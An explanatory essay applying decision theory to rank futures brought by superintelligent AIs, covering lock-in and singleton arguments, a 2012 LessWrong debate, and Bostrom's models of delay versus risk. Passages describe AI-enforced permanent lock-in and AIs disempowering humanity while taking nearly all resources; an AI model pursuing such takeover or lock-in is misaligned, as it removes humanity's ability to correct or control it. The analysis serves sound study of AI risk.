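# Ranking the futures that different superintelligent AIs would bring, and what settling for a worse one would cost

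## What it means to rank futures on one scale

Superintelligent AI is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would outperform people at almost every intellectual task. In this literature, the Singularity is the transition in which machines come to exceed human intelligence and then shape the future. Much of the argument about it concerns whether it would be good or bad, but two good outcomes can still differ enormously in value, so a civilization that settles for the lesser one gives something up. Working out how much requires a way to compare whole futures. Decision theory, the branch of philosophy and economics that studies choice, has a fairly exact account of what such comparisons need.

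### Why choosing an AI could mean choosing a future

Ordinary political choices rarely last, because rulers die, their successors want other things, neighbours invade and armies change sides. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, goes through these causes of change and argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of them. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

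Finnveden and his co-authors think that an institution run by digital minds, if it already had uncontested economic and military power, could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions, with alien civilizations as the most likely interruption. A digital mind can store a detailed set of goals, and copies at many sites protect those goals from any local accident. If several machines run each calculation and the majority answer stands, the chance of an error falls exponentially as the number of machines grows. The institution can also guard against drift in its minds' goals by starting a fresh copy of the original AI and asking for its judgment on hard decisions. With its economic and military power, it can make enough loyal AIs that no rival could overthrow it. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a world order with a single decision-making agency at the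 top a "singleton."

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a concrete case in which a dominant power trains an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, makes every police and military machine obey it, and periodically reloads the original AGI to check that the working systems still comply. The population need not resent this, because the designers of later generations could choose what those generations want. If one AI's goals govern everything that comes after, choosing that AI in effect means choosing the future.

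These arguments concern whether lasting influence is feasible, and something feasible may still be unlikely. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the goals its makers intend, and *AGI and Lock-in* admits that it cannot rule out every source of drift. It also allows that careful moral reflection might lead very different institutions to similar conclusions, in which case the starting goals would matter less. MacAskill is not confident that lasting effects will occur either. He estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, a figure based on judgment rather than data. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his case for the importance of this century and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Still, a real chance of lasting influence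 makes it worth asking which future an AI would bring.

### Sorting, ordering and measuring

Suppose that engineers could build any of three AIs, and that each would bring about a different future.

- Prison: the AI keeps humanity alive in misery, for good.
- Village: ten billion people live on Earth in health and peace, free to do almost anything except leave.
- Expansion: people and their descendants settle thousands of star systems, and their lives go at least as well as lives in Village.

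Someone who claims that these futures lie on "a single scale" might mean only that each is either good or bad. If a future counts as good when it is better than extinction, then Prison is bad and the other two are good. That is enough to reject the AI that would bring about Prison, but not to choose between Village and Expansion.

A stronger claim is that the futures have a complete ordering, meaning that of any two, either one is better or they are equally good. Suppose the order, from worst to best, is Prison, Village, Expansion. There is now a reason to build the Expansion AI, if it works.

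Putting the futures in order may not be enough to rank the AIs. Suppose the Expansion AI has an 80% chance of bringing about Expansion and a 20% chance of bringing about Prison, while the Village AI is certain to bring about Village. Each AI offers what decision theorists call a prospect, a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The order of the three futures does not settle which prospect is better, and averaging their ranks does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why with two even gambles. One has outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which average 3, and the other has outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the first seems better. But if the numbers show only the order of the outcomes, the top one could just as well be 10, and the second gamble would then have the higher average, 5.

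So the choice between the two AIs requires a third and still stronger claim, that the differences between futures have sizes. A scale that represents those sizes is called a cardinal scale. Imagine two people, Ruth and Owen, who agree on which futures are good and on their order, but disagree about the distances between them. On a scale where Prison is 0 and Expansion is 1, Ruth places Village at 0.9 because she thinks it contains most of what matters. Owen places it at 0.55 because he thinks it misses nearly everything a large civilization could achieve. The unreliable AI offers an 80% chance of Expansion and a 20% chance of Prison, which makes it worth 0.8. Ruth should therefore build the Village AI, and Owen should build the unreliable one.

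### How gambles turn an order into a scale

One way to get a number like nine tenths is to find a gamble exactly as good as the thing being rated. Frank Ramsey proposed this method in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We adjust the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she likes it exactly as much as Bangkok for certain. If that happens when the lottery gives Cardiff a 3/4 chance, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale of preference.

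Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, apply the same test to the future of civilization. They put extinction at 0 and the best feasible future, roughly as good a future as humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at 1. Now take any other future, F, and compare having F for certain with a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. If the two are equally good, then

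value of F = (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5.

If the gamble is better than F, F is worth less than 0.5. If F is better, it is worth more than 0.5, and we can find its exact value by raising the chance of the best feasible future until the gamble and F are equally good. If that happens at an 80% chance, F is worth 0.8. The test also makes "twice as good" precise, since the best feasible future is more than twice as good as F exactly when the even gamble is better than F.

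Futures worse than extinction also fit on the scale. If certain extinction is exactly as good as an even gamble between the best feasible future and Prison, then Prison is worth −1, because only that value makes the gamble average 0, the value of extinction.

The method works only if judgments about prospects hang together in a certain way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
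- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as C, then any prospect that is at least as good as B is also at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the order, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble that offers B is at least as good as one that offers A with the same probability, as long as the rest of the two gambles is identical.

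They proved that anyone whose judgments meet all four can assign each outcome a number so that the better of two prospects always has the higher expected value, which is the average of its outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities.

Continuity guarantees that every future between extinction and the best feasible one has a gamble between those two that matches it. Independence allows that gamble to replace the future wherever the future appears. Suppose a prospect offers an even chance of Village and of the best feasible future, and Village is worth 0.8. Replace Village with its matching gamble, an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction. The prospect now has a 90% chance of the best feasible future (half of 80%, plus 50%) and a 10% chance of extinction, so it is worth 0.9. Any prospect over these futures reduces in the same way to a single chance of the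 best one, and a higher chance is better. Completeness ensures that any two prospects can be compared, and transitivity ensures that the comparisons never form a cycle.

### What the numbers leave open

The zero and the unit are conventions, as they are for temperature. If the traveller's scale runs from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok moves from 0.75 to 4, but her preferences are the same. Ruth puts Village at 0.9 when Prison is the zero point. If extinction is at 0 and Prison at −1, with Expansion still at 1, her 0.9 becomes 0.8 and Owen's 0.55 becomes 0.1. Any such change preserves the ratios between differences, so if one gap is twice another on one version of the scale, it is twice the other on every version.

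Combining several people's views on this scale can be misleading. Ruth's 0.8 and Owen's 0.1 are both fractions of the gap between extinction and Expansion, but the method doesn't show whether that gap matters as much on Owen's view as on Ruth's.

The scale does not presuppose utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing and that people should always bring it about. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, a moral view can place every outcome on the scale without telling people always to pursue the best one. An outcome can also include more than wellbeing. Someone who thinks it matters how a civilization came about can count "Expansion, reached by deceiving the public" as a different and worse outcome than Expansion reached honestly. Absolute prohibitions are harder to fit on the scale. If no benefit could ever justify killing an innocent person,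 it is unclear what to do about the many acts that carry a tiny chance of killing one.

Each of the four conditions has critics. Completeness fails if two futures are incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that transitivity can fail when different features matter in different comparisons. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means. Continuity conflicts with many people's feeling that no chance of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10, though the same people will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. The objection is stronger for futures. Someone could hold that no chance of Prison is acceptable whatever the prize, and for that person no gamble involving Prison would be as good as Village.

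The best-known challenge to independence is a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one version, a ticket is drawn from 100. Many people would rather have $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn than a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. If the prize on those 66 tickets is changed to nothing in both options, many of the same people switch, and prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. This switch violates independence, because both options changed in the same way. The people who switch seem to care about certainty itself, and few observers find them obviously irrational.

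Suppose that Owen thinks Village would be only a small fraction as good as Expansion, but also thinks it wrong to stake humanity's survival on anything short of near-certainty. He will turn down gambles with extinction that his view of Village seems to favour. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern method, his refusal shows that Village is worth more to him than he supposed. Critics such as the philosopher Lara Buchak would say that it shows his attitude to risk, and that the value of an outcome is separate from a person's willingness to gamble for it. Anyone who adopts the scale rejects her view on this point, and a figure such as 0.5 should be read as a claim about which gambles are worth taking.

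### Opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of an option is the value lost by taking it when a better one was available. On a cardinal scale it is a difference:

opportunity cost = value of the best available option − value of the option taken.

Sorting futures into good and bad can hide the loss from choosing Village over Expansion, because both count as good. Ranking all the futures from worst to best shows that there is a loss, but not how large it is. We can calculate its size by putting the futures on a scale with extinction at 0 and Expansion at 1. If both AIs were sure to work, choosing Village would lose 0.2 by Ruth's values and 0.9 by Owen's.

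When outcomes are uncertain, we use expected values. The AI with an 80% chance of Expansion and a 20% chance of Prison is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For Owen, whose Village is worth 0.1, choosing the safe AI has an opportunity cost of 0.5. For Ruth, the safe AI is the best option, so choosing it has no opportunity cost, while choosing the gamble has an opportunity cost of 0.2.

Only available futures count toward opportunity cost. If nobody can build an AI that would bring about Expansion, and waiting would not change that, then Expansion is not available, and Village has no opportunity cost even for Owen.

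## A forum exchange on whether a Singularity can be called good or bad

The argument that settling for a good AI has an opportunity cost goes back at least to a 2012 comment thread on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of AI. On 13 April of that year, davidad (2012) posted *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience*, which described his plan to simulate a nematode worm's nervous system on a computer. Davidad is the online name of David Dalrymple, then a 20-year-old doctoral student in biophysics at Harvard. A commenter, XiXiDu, asked him how projects like this might change the chance of a "positive or negative Singularity". Much of the discussion that followed was about whether those two labels are enough.

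### Technology as the measure of a future

Dalrymple replied that he valued technological progress "as an intrinsic good", which made it hard for him to call a Singularity positive or negative. He also rejected the idea that someone could build a superintelligence and attach any goal to it, such as making as many paperclips as possible. He expected a very intelligent machine to suspend such a compulsion while it developed mining and space travel, or to rid itself of it. He added that, by his own moral standards, it was wrong to say that people should hold technology back to preserve the human status quo when they could evolve into a superior civilization and eventually give way to it.

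Another commenter, Wei Dai, raised the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human values are complex and fragile and that most ways of building an AI would miss them. Dalrymple thought this was essentially true, but it did not trouble him. He argued that people today do not have the values of humans in 50,000 BC and that nobody regrets that. He was "skeptical of our authority to pass judgement" on the values of a civilization far more advanced than ours.

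Wei Dai asked whether Dalrymple meant by that remark that nobody today can rank advanced civilizations at all, or that we can rank them and should do it mainly by their technology. As a test, Wei Dai described a singleton run by uploads (human minds running on computers) that takes over the world and then stops technological progress early to preserve stability. Dalrymple answered that he did judge civilizations by their technology, and that this outcome would be worse than others.

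If he had said that he could not rank advanced civilizations, there would have been little left to discuss, because he would have had no reason to prefer one AI to another when both would lead to advanced civilizations. But he ranks them by technology, and by that measure one Singularity can be better than another.

Dalrymple defended the scale by arguing that, over the long term, technological progress is "a fairly good indicator for lack of suffering", citing the contrast between Europe and Africa. He also argued that technology is easier to define than pleasure, happiness or suffering, because we can use sophistication or integrated information as a proxy for it. Sophistication, a concept from the mathematics of algorithms, is roughly the length of the shortest description of the patterns in an object, leaving out whatever is random. Integrated information, which the neuroscientist Giulio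 Tononi introduced, roughly measures how much the parts of a system do together beyond what they would do separately. In another discussion on the forum, davidad said he was confident that Tononi was "on to something", but less sure that it deserved the name consciousness.

He liked these measures because we can calculate them without first deciding which parts of the universe count as separate individuals, whereas adding up pleasure requires deciding whose pleasure to include. He also thought that a machine able to rewrite itself would need a concept of pleasure very different from ours, since otherwise it would maximize its own pleasure and lose interest in everything else.

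Counting individuals is a real problem, and digital minds that can copy themselves make it worse. But Dalrymple offered two proxies, sophistication and integrated information, and did not show that they rank civilizations in the same order. A vast archive that nobody reads could have high sophistication, because it contains many patterns, and almost no integrated information, because its parts do not affect one another. Most people would not call it advanced technology either.

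### What the measure leaves out

Wei Dai answered the claim about suffering with two examples. Farmers had better technology than hunter-gatherers, but it is far from obvious that they suffered less. A universe without life or technology would have less suffering than either group. If lack of suffering were all that mattered, that universe would be better than any civilization, so a person who values technology must also value it for some other reason.

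Dalrymple had made the claim about suffering in reply to an earlier question from Wei Dai, who described two futures with similar levels of technology. One is full of happiness and free of suffering. In the other, people and AIs struggle just to survive and reproduce. The two are equally good on a scale that measures only technology, so Wei Dai asked whether Dalrymple was really "virtually indifferent" between them. Dalrymple defended technology in general but didn't answer directly. Very few people would be indifferent, which suggests that technology is at most one of the things that matter.

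Dalrymple could have used suffering to break ties in technology. But exact ties would be rare, and in every other case the smallest lead in technology would outweigh any amount of suffering. To give suffering more weight, he would have to say how much technology makes up for how much suffering, which would require a measure of suffering after all.

The argument from ease of definition is no stronger. Wei Dai compared it to wanting to maximize the smoothness of the universe because smoothness is even easier to define than technology, which would be absurd. Being easy to measure doesn't make a thing worth caring about, though it may make it a useful proxy for something we already care about that is harder to measure.

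Wei Dai also asked whether Dalrymple valued technology as an end or as a proxy for something like "life being good". XiXiDu tried to answer for him, and Dalrymple replied, "I couldn't have said it better myself." XiXiDu took his view to be that complexity is the one feature of a future that we can rate, and that more complexity leads to new kinds of value, worth having even if they are alien to us. On this view, a society of paperclip-making AIs that explored the universe and enjoyed itself in its own way would be no less valuable than a future based on our own wishes.

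On this account, the case for complexity depends on the prediction that value will reliably come with it. To check that prediction, we would need an independent idea of what is valuable, but Dalrymple had turned to complexity because he thought the usual ideas were too vague to use.

In his last reply to Dalrymple, Wei Dai admitted that he could not define suffering. But he thought that if someone made him smarter and gave him a few decades, he could probably find a definition, along with a way to reach the same technology with less suffering. He asked whether Dalrymple would give him that chance. Dalrymple would have to be pretty sure that nobody can ever define suffering, or that nobody can reduce it much without giving up technology, to see no point in it. He would have to be equally sure about every other value that Wei Dai might name. Similar reasoning lies behind proposals for AIs that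 would work out what is good.

XiXiDu also doubted this, arguing that a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence and asked how to reduce the suffering of chimpanzees would probably suggest democracy, health insurance and supermarkets, which the other chimpanzees would not appreciate. A much smarter Wei Dai might likewise give an answer that the present one would not want. Wei Dai said he was not claiming a conclusive case and only wanted to introduce some doubt. He mentioned that Yudkowsky had once been a technophile like Dalrymple and had changed his mind. Dalrymple did not reply to this part of the thread.

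### Good AIs and better ones

Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, objected to the labels. "A uniform category of 'good' or 'positive' fails to compare its elements," he wrote. One AI might be much better than another even if both are good, so settling for the worse one has an opportunity cost. He argued that any difference between the two may be significant because the consequences are astronomical in scale, so it is important to create one of the better possible AIs and not the one that "technology would stumble on by default". We can use "Default AI" to mean the superintelligent AI that technical progress would produce if nobody made a special effort to choose its goals.

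Nesov's point holds even for someone who measures the future by its technology. Dalrymple had already agreed that a world that stops inventing early is worse than one that keeps inventing. So by his own standard, some AIs would bring better futures than others, and the Default AI might not bring one of the best.

A more recent forum essay, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), describes a future in which AIs care about humanity just enough to keep it alive and well but take almost everything else. Even if humanity kept only one of the about 4 billion galaxies that the essay counts as within reach, this future would count as good because it is better than extinction. A future in which humanity has all the galaxies also counts as good, and how much better it is depends on how much value the extra resources would add. Owen, who put Village far below Expansion, would say that they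 add a great deal, and Ruth would say that they add much less.

### How large stakes justify effort

We can make Nesov's argument exact. Let V be the value at stake, the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future. Suppose that AI A would secure a fraction qA of V and that AI B would secure a fraction qB. Building B instead of A has an extra cost c, measured in the same units as V. B is worth the cost if

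V(qB − qA) > c.

Dividing both sides by V shows how large the improvement has to be:

qB − qA > c/V.

Suppose the extra cost is 1,000 units. If V is 10,000 units, B has to secure over 10 percentage points more of the value at stake than A. If V is a billion units, just over one part in a million more is enough. A large V can therefore justify a great effort for a small gain, and people can agree to make that effort while disagreeing about whether V is a billion or a trillion.

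The effort might not work. If it has a probability r of giving us B and otherwise leaves us with A, the left side of the first inequality becomes rV(qB − qA). With V at a billion and a gap of 0.1 between the fractions, an effort that uses 1,000 units is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1 in 100,000. There is reason to be suspicious of such a calculation, because nobody can estimate so small a probability with much confidence, and a large enough V would justify the effort on almost any guess. Many projects will also look better than doing nothing when V is enormous, so we still have to compare them with one another to choose one.

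The argument also requires that c does not grow with V. Spending on salaries and computers meets this condition, but an added risk of extinction does not, because the expected loss from it is a share of V.

### Why large stakes do not by themselves justify risk

Suppose that each AI has some chance of total failure, which leaves nothing of value. Call these chances pA and pB. The expected value of choosing A is

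(1 − pA) × qA × V + pA × 0,

and the formula for B is the same with B's numbers. If we set aside the cost c, B is better when (1 − pB)qBV > (1 − pA)qAV. Since V multiplies both sides, we can divide by it:

(1 − pB)qB > (1 − pA)qA.

The size of the stakes has dropped out. Suppose A would secure half of the value at stake (qA = 0.5) and has a 10% chance of failure (pA = 0.1), while B would secure nine tenths (qB = 0.9) and has a 60% chance of failure (pB = 0.6).

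- A: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45
- B: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

A is the better choice, even though B would bring a future nearly twice as good if it worked. Doubling V doubles the expected value of both AIs, so A stays ahead and the loss from choosing B, 0.09V, also doubles. At a 60% chance of failure, B would be worse than A even if success meant the best feasible future, because B's expected value would then be only 0.4V. B would become the better choice only if its builders brought its chance of failure below 50%.

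If we put the cost back in, B is worth building when

V[(1 − pB)qB − (1 − pA)qA] > c.

In the example, the expression in square brackets is −0.09, so B is not worth building however large V is. If researchers could reduce B's chance of failure from 60% to 30%, B would be worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, which is 0.18 more than A. A large V would then justify spending a great deal on that research, but it would not justify building B before the research succeeds.

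A failure could also be worse than extinction. If failure means Prison, at −1, then A is worth 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 and B is worth 0.36 − 0.6 = −0.24. V still drops out, and B now looks much worse.

However, V drops out only if the fractions stay the same as V changes, and sometimes they do not. If someone thinks the value of a future depends on how many people live well in it, then Village, with its ten billion people on Earth, is worth the same to them however many galaxies are within reach, so its fraction of V falls as V rises. Suppose Village is certain and worth 100 units, and the alternative is B, a gamble worth 0.36V. If V is 200, B is worth 72 and Village is better. If V is 1,000, B is worth 360 and the gamble is better. Larger stakes favour more risk in this case because the safe option cannot make use of the extra resources. Anyone who argues that large stakes justify taking a risk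 therefore needs to show that the safer option is limited in this way.

Elsewhere in the thread, Dalrymple argued for ignoring the chance of failure. He had said he had "the utmost faith in Nature" to make everything better on average in the end, and Nesov had replied that the laws of physics don't care. Dalrymple agreed that "faith" was the right word, but gave the best argument he could. He started from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which many alternative futures exist. With some assumptions about how value changes over time, he concluded that the value of each future either approaches zero or grows without limit. He proposed to disregard the futures whose value approaches zero, because nobody in them will remember us or anything we did, and to act as if only the others existed. The commenter Andy McKenzie objected that this seems to assume we can't push futures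 toward one outcome or the other.

In the example of the two AIs, disregarding the failures means setting pA and pB to zero. B then ranks higher, at 0.9 against 0.5, even if it is almost certain to kill everyone. McKenzie's objection seems right, because the choice between A and B changes how likely failure is.

### What Dalrymple has said since

Five of Dalrymple's comments in the davidad thread now carry a notice that he no longer endorses them. They include his first reply about the Singularity and his agreement with XiXiDu's summary. The notices give no dates or reasons, but he explained how his views changed in *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He traced his early optimism to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which he came across when he was eight. For years he took it for granted that very smart machines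 would also be very wise.

Dalrymple changed his mind because of AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go without studying any human games and beat an earlier version that had learned from them. He concluded that an AI could become extremely good at something destructive without absorbing anything from people. He later directed Safeguarded AI, a British government programme that aims to keep untrustworthy AI in a secure container and use only outputs that come with a proof of safety.

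He described how his views had changed in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a written conversation with Gabriel Alfour from January 2026. From 1999 to 2012, he wrote, he believed that "being superhuman in all cognitive domains implies being superhuman at morality". From 2016 to 2023 he believed that systems like AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, were strong evidence that a system can have strategic ability without moral ability. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes that in practice the most efficient way to gain strategic ability involves learning basically all human concepts and finding more coherent versions of them. He thinks this makes it "much much easier than I had thought" to build an AI that behaves well.

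He has not returned to his 2012 position, because he no longer treats technology as the measure of a good future. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said that some moral claims are truer than others. He thinks human values matter because cultural evolution has brought people close enough to the truth to reach it by reflection. He still expects biological humans to have no power in a hundred years, and still thinks this is not necessarily bad. But he said it "would be bad" to leave behind beings with no self-awareness, and he made no exception for beings with advanced technology. In 2012 he had doubted that we have the authority to make such a judgment.

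Alfour does not think anyone, human or machine, has yet discovered a general concept of goodness. In the *Dialogue* he argues that language models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the phrasing, and that people who spend a long time talking to a model come to think more like it. Dalrymple says talking to language models restored his own confidence, and he acknowledges that this should make some readers very suspicious. His change of mind is therefore weak evidence for anyone who has not had the same experience.

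According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction in January 2026, from between 40% and 50% to between 5% and 8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. By July his estimate was below 5%. If he is right, the Default AI may be safer and better than Nesov feared, and the gain from choosing another AI may be small. Even a small gain could be worth a lot of effort. Suppose each AI has a 5% chance of total failure, and that if it doesn't fail, the Default AI would secure 0.95 of the value at stake, V, and a better one 0.96. The better AI is then worth 0.0095V more. If V is a billion units, that is 9.5 million units, far more than the 1,000 we might give up to get it.

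## Waiting for a safer superintelligence: what delay costs

Sometimes the safer alternative to an AI is the same AI built later, after more safety research. But waiting loses the value that could have been created in the meantime. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates this loss and concludes that it is enormous, but that a small gain in safety is worth far more.

### Lives lost per second

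Stars are already burning fuel that a civilization could use to support worthwhile lives. Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. His main estimate assumes that people could live as minds running on computers, and it uses three rough figures:

- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
- A computer built around one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second.
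- A human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and simulating its surroundings adds little.

Dividing the second figure by the third gives 10²⁵ minds per star, or 10³⁸ for the supercluster. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom puts at about 10²⁹ lives per second. He also gives a lower estimate for readers who doubt that computers could support minds. If about ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives.

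The two results differ by a factor of about 10¹⁶, and the figure for a star's computing power comes from an unpublished manuscript. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. He also assumes that these lives would be worth living, that each extra life adds as much value as the last, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived. He thinks the last two can be relaxed somewhat. But Ruth, who thinks Village already contains most of what matters, would not accept that trillions of further lives add value in proportion to their number.

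Bostrom's estimate covers only the loss from settling space later. People now often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from never settling it at all, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* notes.

### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom argues that even if one second is worth ten trillion lives, a utilitarian should give preventing existential catastrophe priority over speeding up technology. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of the future's potential value, would lose nearly all of what is attainable. Even a long delay would lose only a tiny fraction, because galaxies last for billions of years and nothing people do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than decades. He calculates that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay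 of over 10 million years. This fits a rule he proposed in 2002, to maximize the chance of an acceptable outcome.

The reasoning rests on a simple rule. Let V be the value attainable if the transition to superintelligence succeeds today, and p the chance that it does. Suppose that each year of delay loses a fraction r of V, and that waiting t years raises the chance of success to p + g. Waiting is better when

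(p + g) × (1 − rt) × V > p × V.

V cancels, as it did in the comparison of two AIs. When rt is small, what remains is approximately

g/p > rt.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the proportional increase in the chance of success is greater than the fraction of value lost to the delay.

Bostrom's figures imply that r is about one billionth a year if success is already likely. One percentage point is then about 1% of the present chance, and that 1% is spread over 10 million years. Suppose an AI launched today has a 50% chance of success, and its builders could wait a century. The delay would lose one ten-millionth of the attainable value, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success above 50.000005%. A rise to 51% would justify waiting up to 20 million years. By the main estimate, a century's delay that achieved this rise would still lose 10³⁸ lives, but it would save far more in expectation.

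This result depends on r being tiny, and r could be much larger for two reasons. The first is that someone may care less about the future simply because it is later. If they value each year's goods 1% less than the previous year's, a century of delay loses about 63% of the value, and the chance of success would have to nearly triple to make up for it.

The other is the danger of waiting. If humanity has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of destroying itself in some way that superintelligence would prevent, r is about a thousandth, a million times larger than Bostrom's figures imply. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background risk against the one-off risk of launching an AI. In this model, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk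 of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. So a person who cares about the whole future may still have a reason to hurry, but almost entirely because of the other dangers rather than the wasted starlight.

### Counting only people alive now

Many people do not think that failing to create a future person is a loss to anyone. On a person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist, or who will exist whatever we do, matters. Bostrom reasoned in 2003 that if nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would deprive each person of about 40 years of life. He thought this would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, and so not an overriding priority on this view. But he also thought it unwise to assume less than a 1% chance that some people alive now will benefit. Their gain might be enormous, but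 only if they live long enough to receive it. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against deaths from old age during the wait.

The same rule applies, with r as the share of living people who die each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts current deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That is roughly 0.75% of a population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose a superintelligence would prevent practically all of these deaths if it worked and would kill everyone if it failed. To be worthwhile, each year of waiting must then raise the chance of success by about 0.75% of its present level. If the chance is 80% now, it has to be above 80.6% next year, so the risk has to fall from 20% to below 19.4%.

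This is over seven million times the improvement required in the calculation for the whole future, but it is not obviously out of reach for a year of safety research. The required improvement is smaller if superintelligence would prevent only some deaths, falling to a little under 0.4% if it would prevent half.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

The 2026 paper develops this calculation in detail. Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence with surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching now gives people a longer expected life than never launching when

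(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Usually, though, the alternative to launching now is launching later. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety research reduces the risk by the same percentage each year, and looks for the launch date that gives the most expected years of life. The table below shows some of his results, with columns for different levels of risk if the launch took place today.

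| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The rule for trading delay against risk explains the pattern. An average of 40 years left to live corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, so waiting is worthwhile as long as each year raises the chance of success by more than about 2.5% of its current value. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a gain of exactly 2.5%, so there is little reason to wait. If the risk is 50%, the same rate of progress raises the chance from 50% to 55%, a gain of 10%, and waiting is clearly better. When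 progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits are therefore justified when the risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

The annual death rate of 2.5% is more than three times the actual rate of about 0.75%. Bostrom chose it because a constant rate has to be that high to give an average remaining life of 40 years. But the death rate of people alive today starts low and rises as they age, so the model exaggerates how many of them would die during a short wait. If we put 0.75% into his formula and change nothing else, the 8.1-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate will rise during that time, but the right answer on these assumptions is much closer to a decade than to eight months.

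Other changes matter less. With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in the table is 9.4 years. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the wait rises to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, it falls to 6.7 years. If, in addition, people value extra years less the more of them they have, it is 8.4 years. In this case, Bostrom's model therefore supports waiting several years and then launching with about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

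His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then pausing before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the real system to study. In one version he assumes that the system already exists and that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years after that, and 2% from then on. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the second period ends. If it starts at 5%, the best pause is 0.3 years, when the first period ends. The assumed schedule thus almost directly determines the length of the pause, and nobody has yet been able to measure how safety research would go on such a system.

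Bostrom does not think the model is enough to decide policy. A pause might come too early, move research to less careful countries or into the military, or become a permanent ban. In *Import AI 445*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, similarly concluded from the paper that slowing down might make sense at the very end but is risky.

### Replies to the model

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, where most objections were to counting only the lifespans of existing people. Jan Kulveit pointed out that, besides long and healthy lives, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He argued that these wishes belong in the calculation even if future people do not. Bostrom replied that although concern for children favours waiting, concern for elderly parents favours hurrying. He agreed that people also want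 the world not to end, and left that for a separate analysis of extinction risk.

The commenter habryka compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who would kill others to avoid dying. By the same reasoning, he argued, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If any had done so, we would probably not be here. The simple model supports his argument. It implies that a generation with 40 years left should have accepted a 96% chance of extinction for a 4% chance of living 1,400 years, because the gamble gives an expected 56 years of life.

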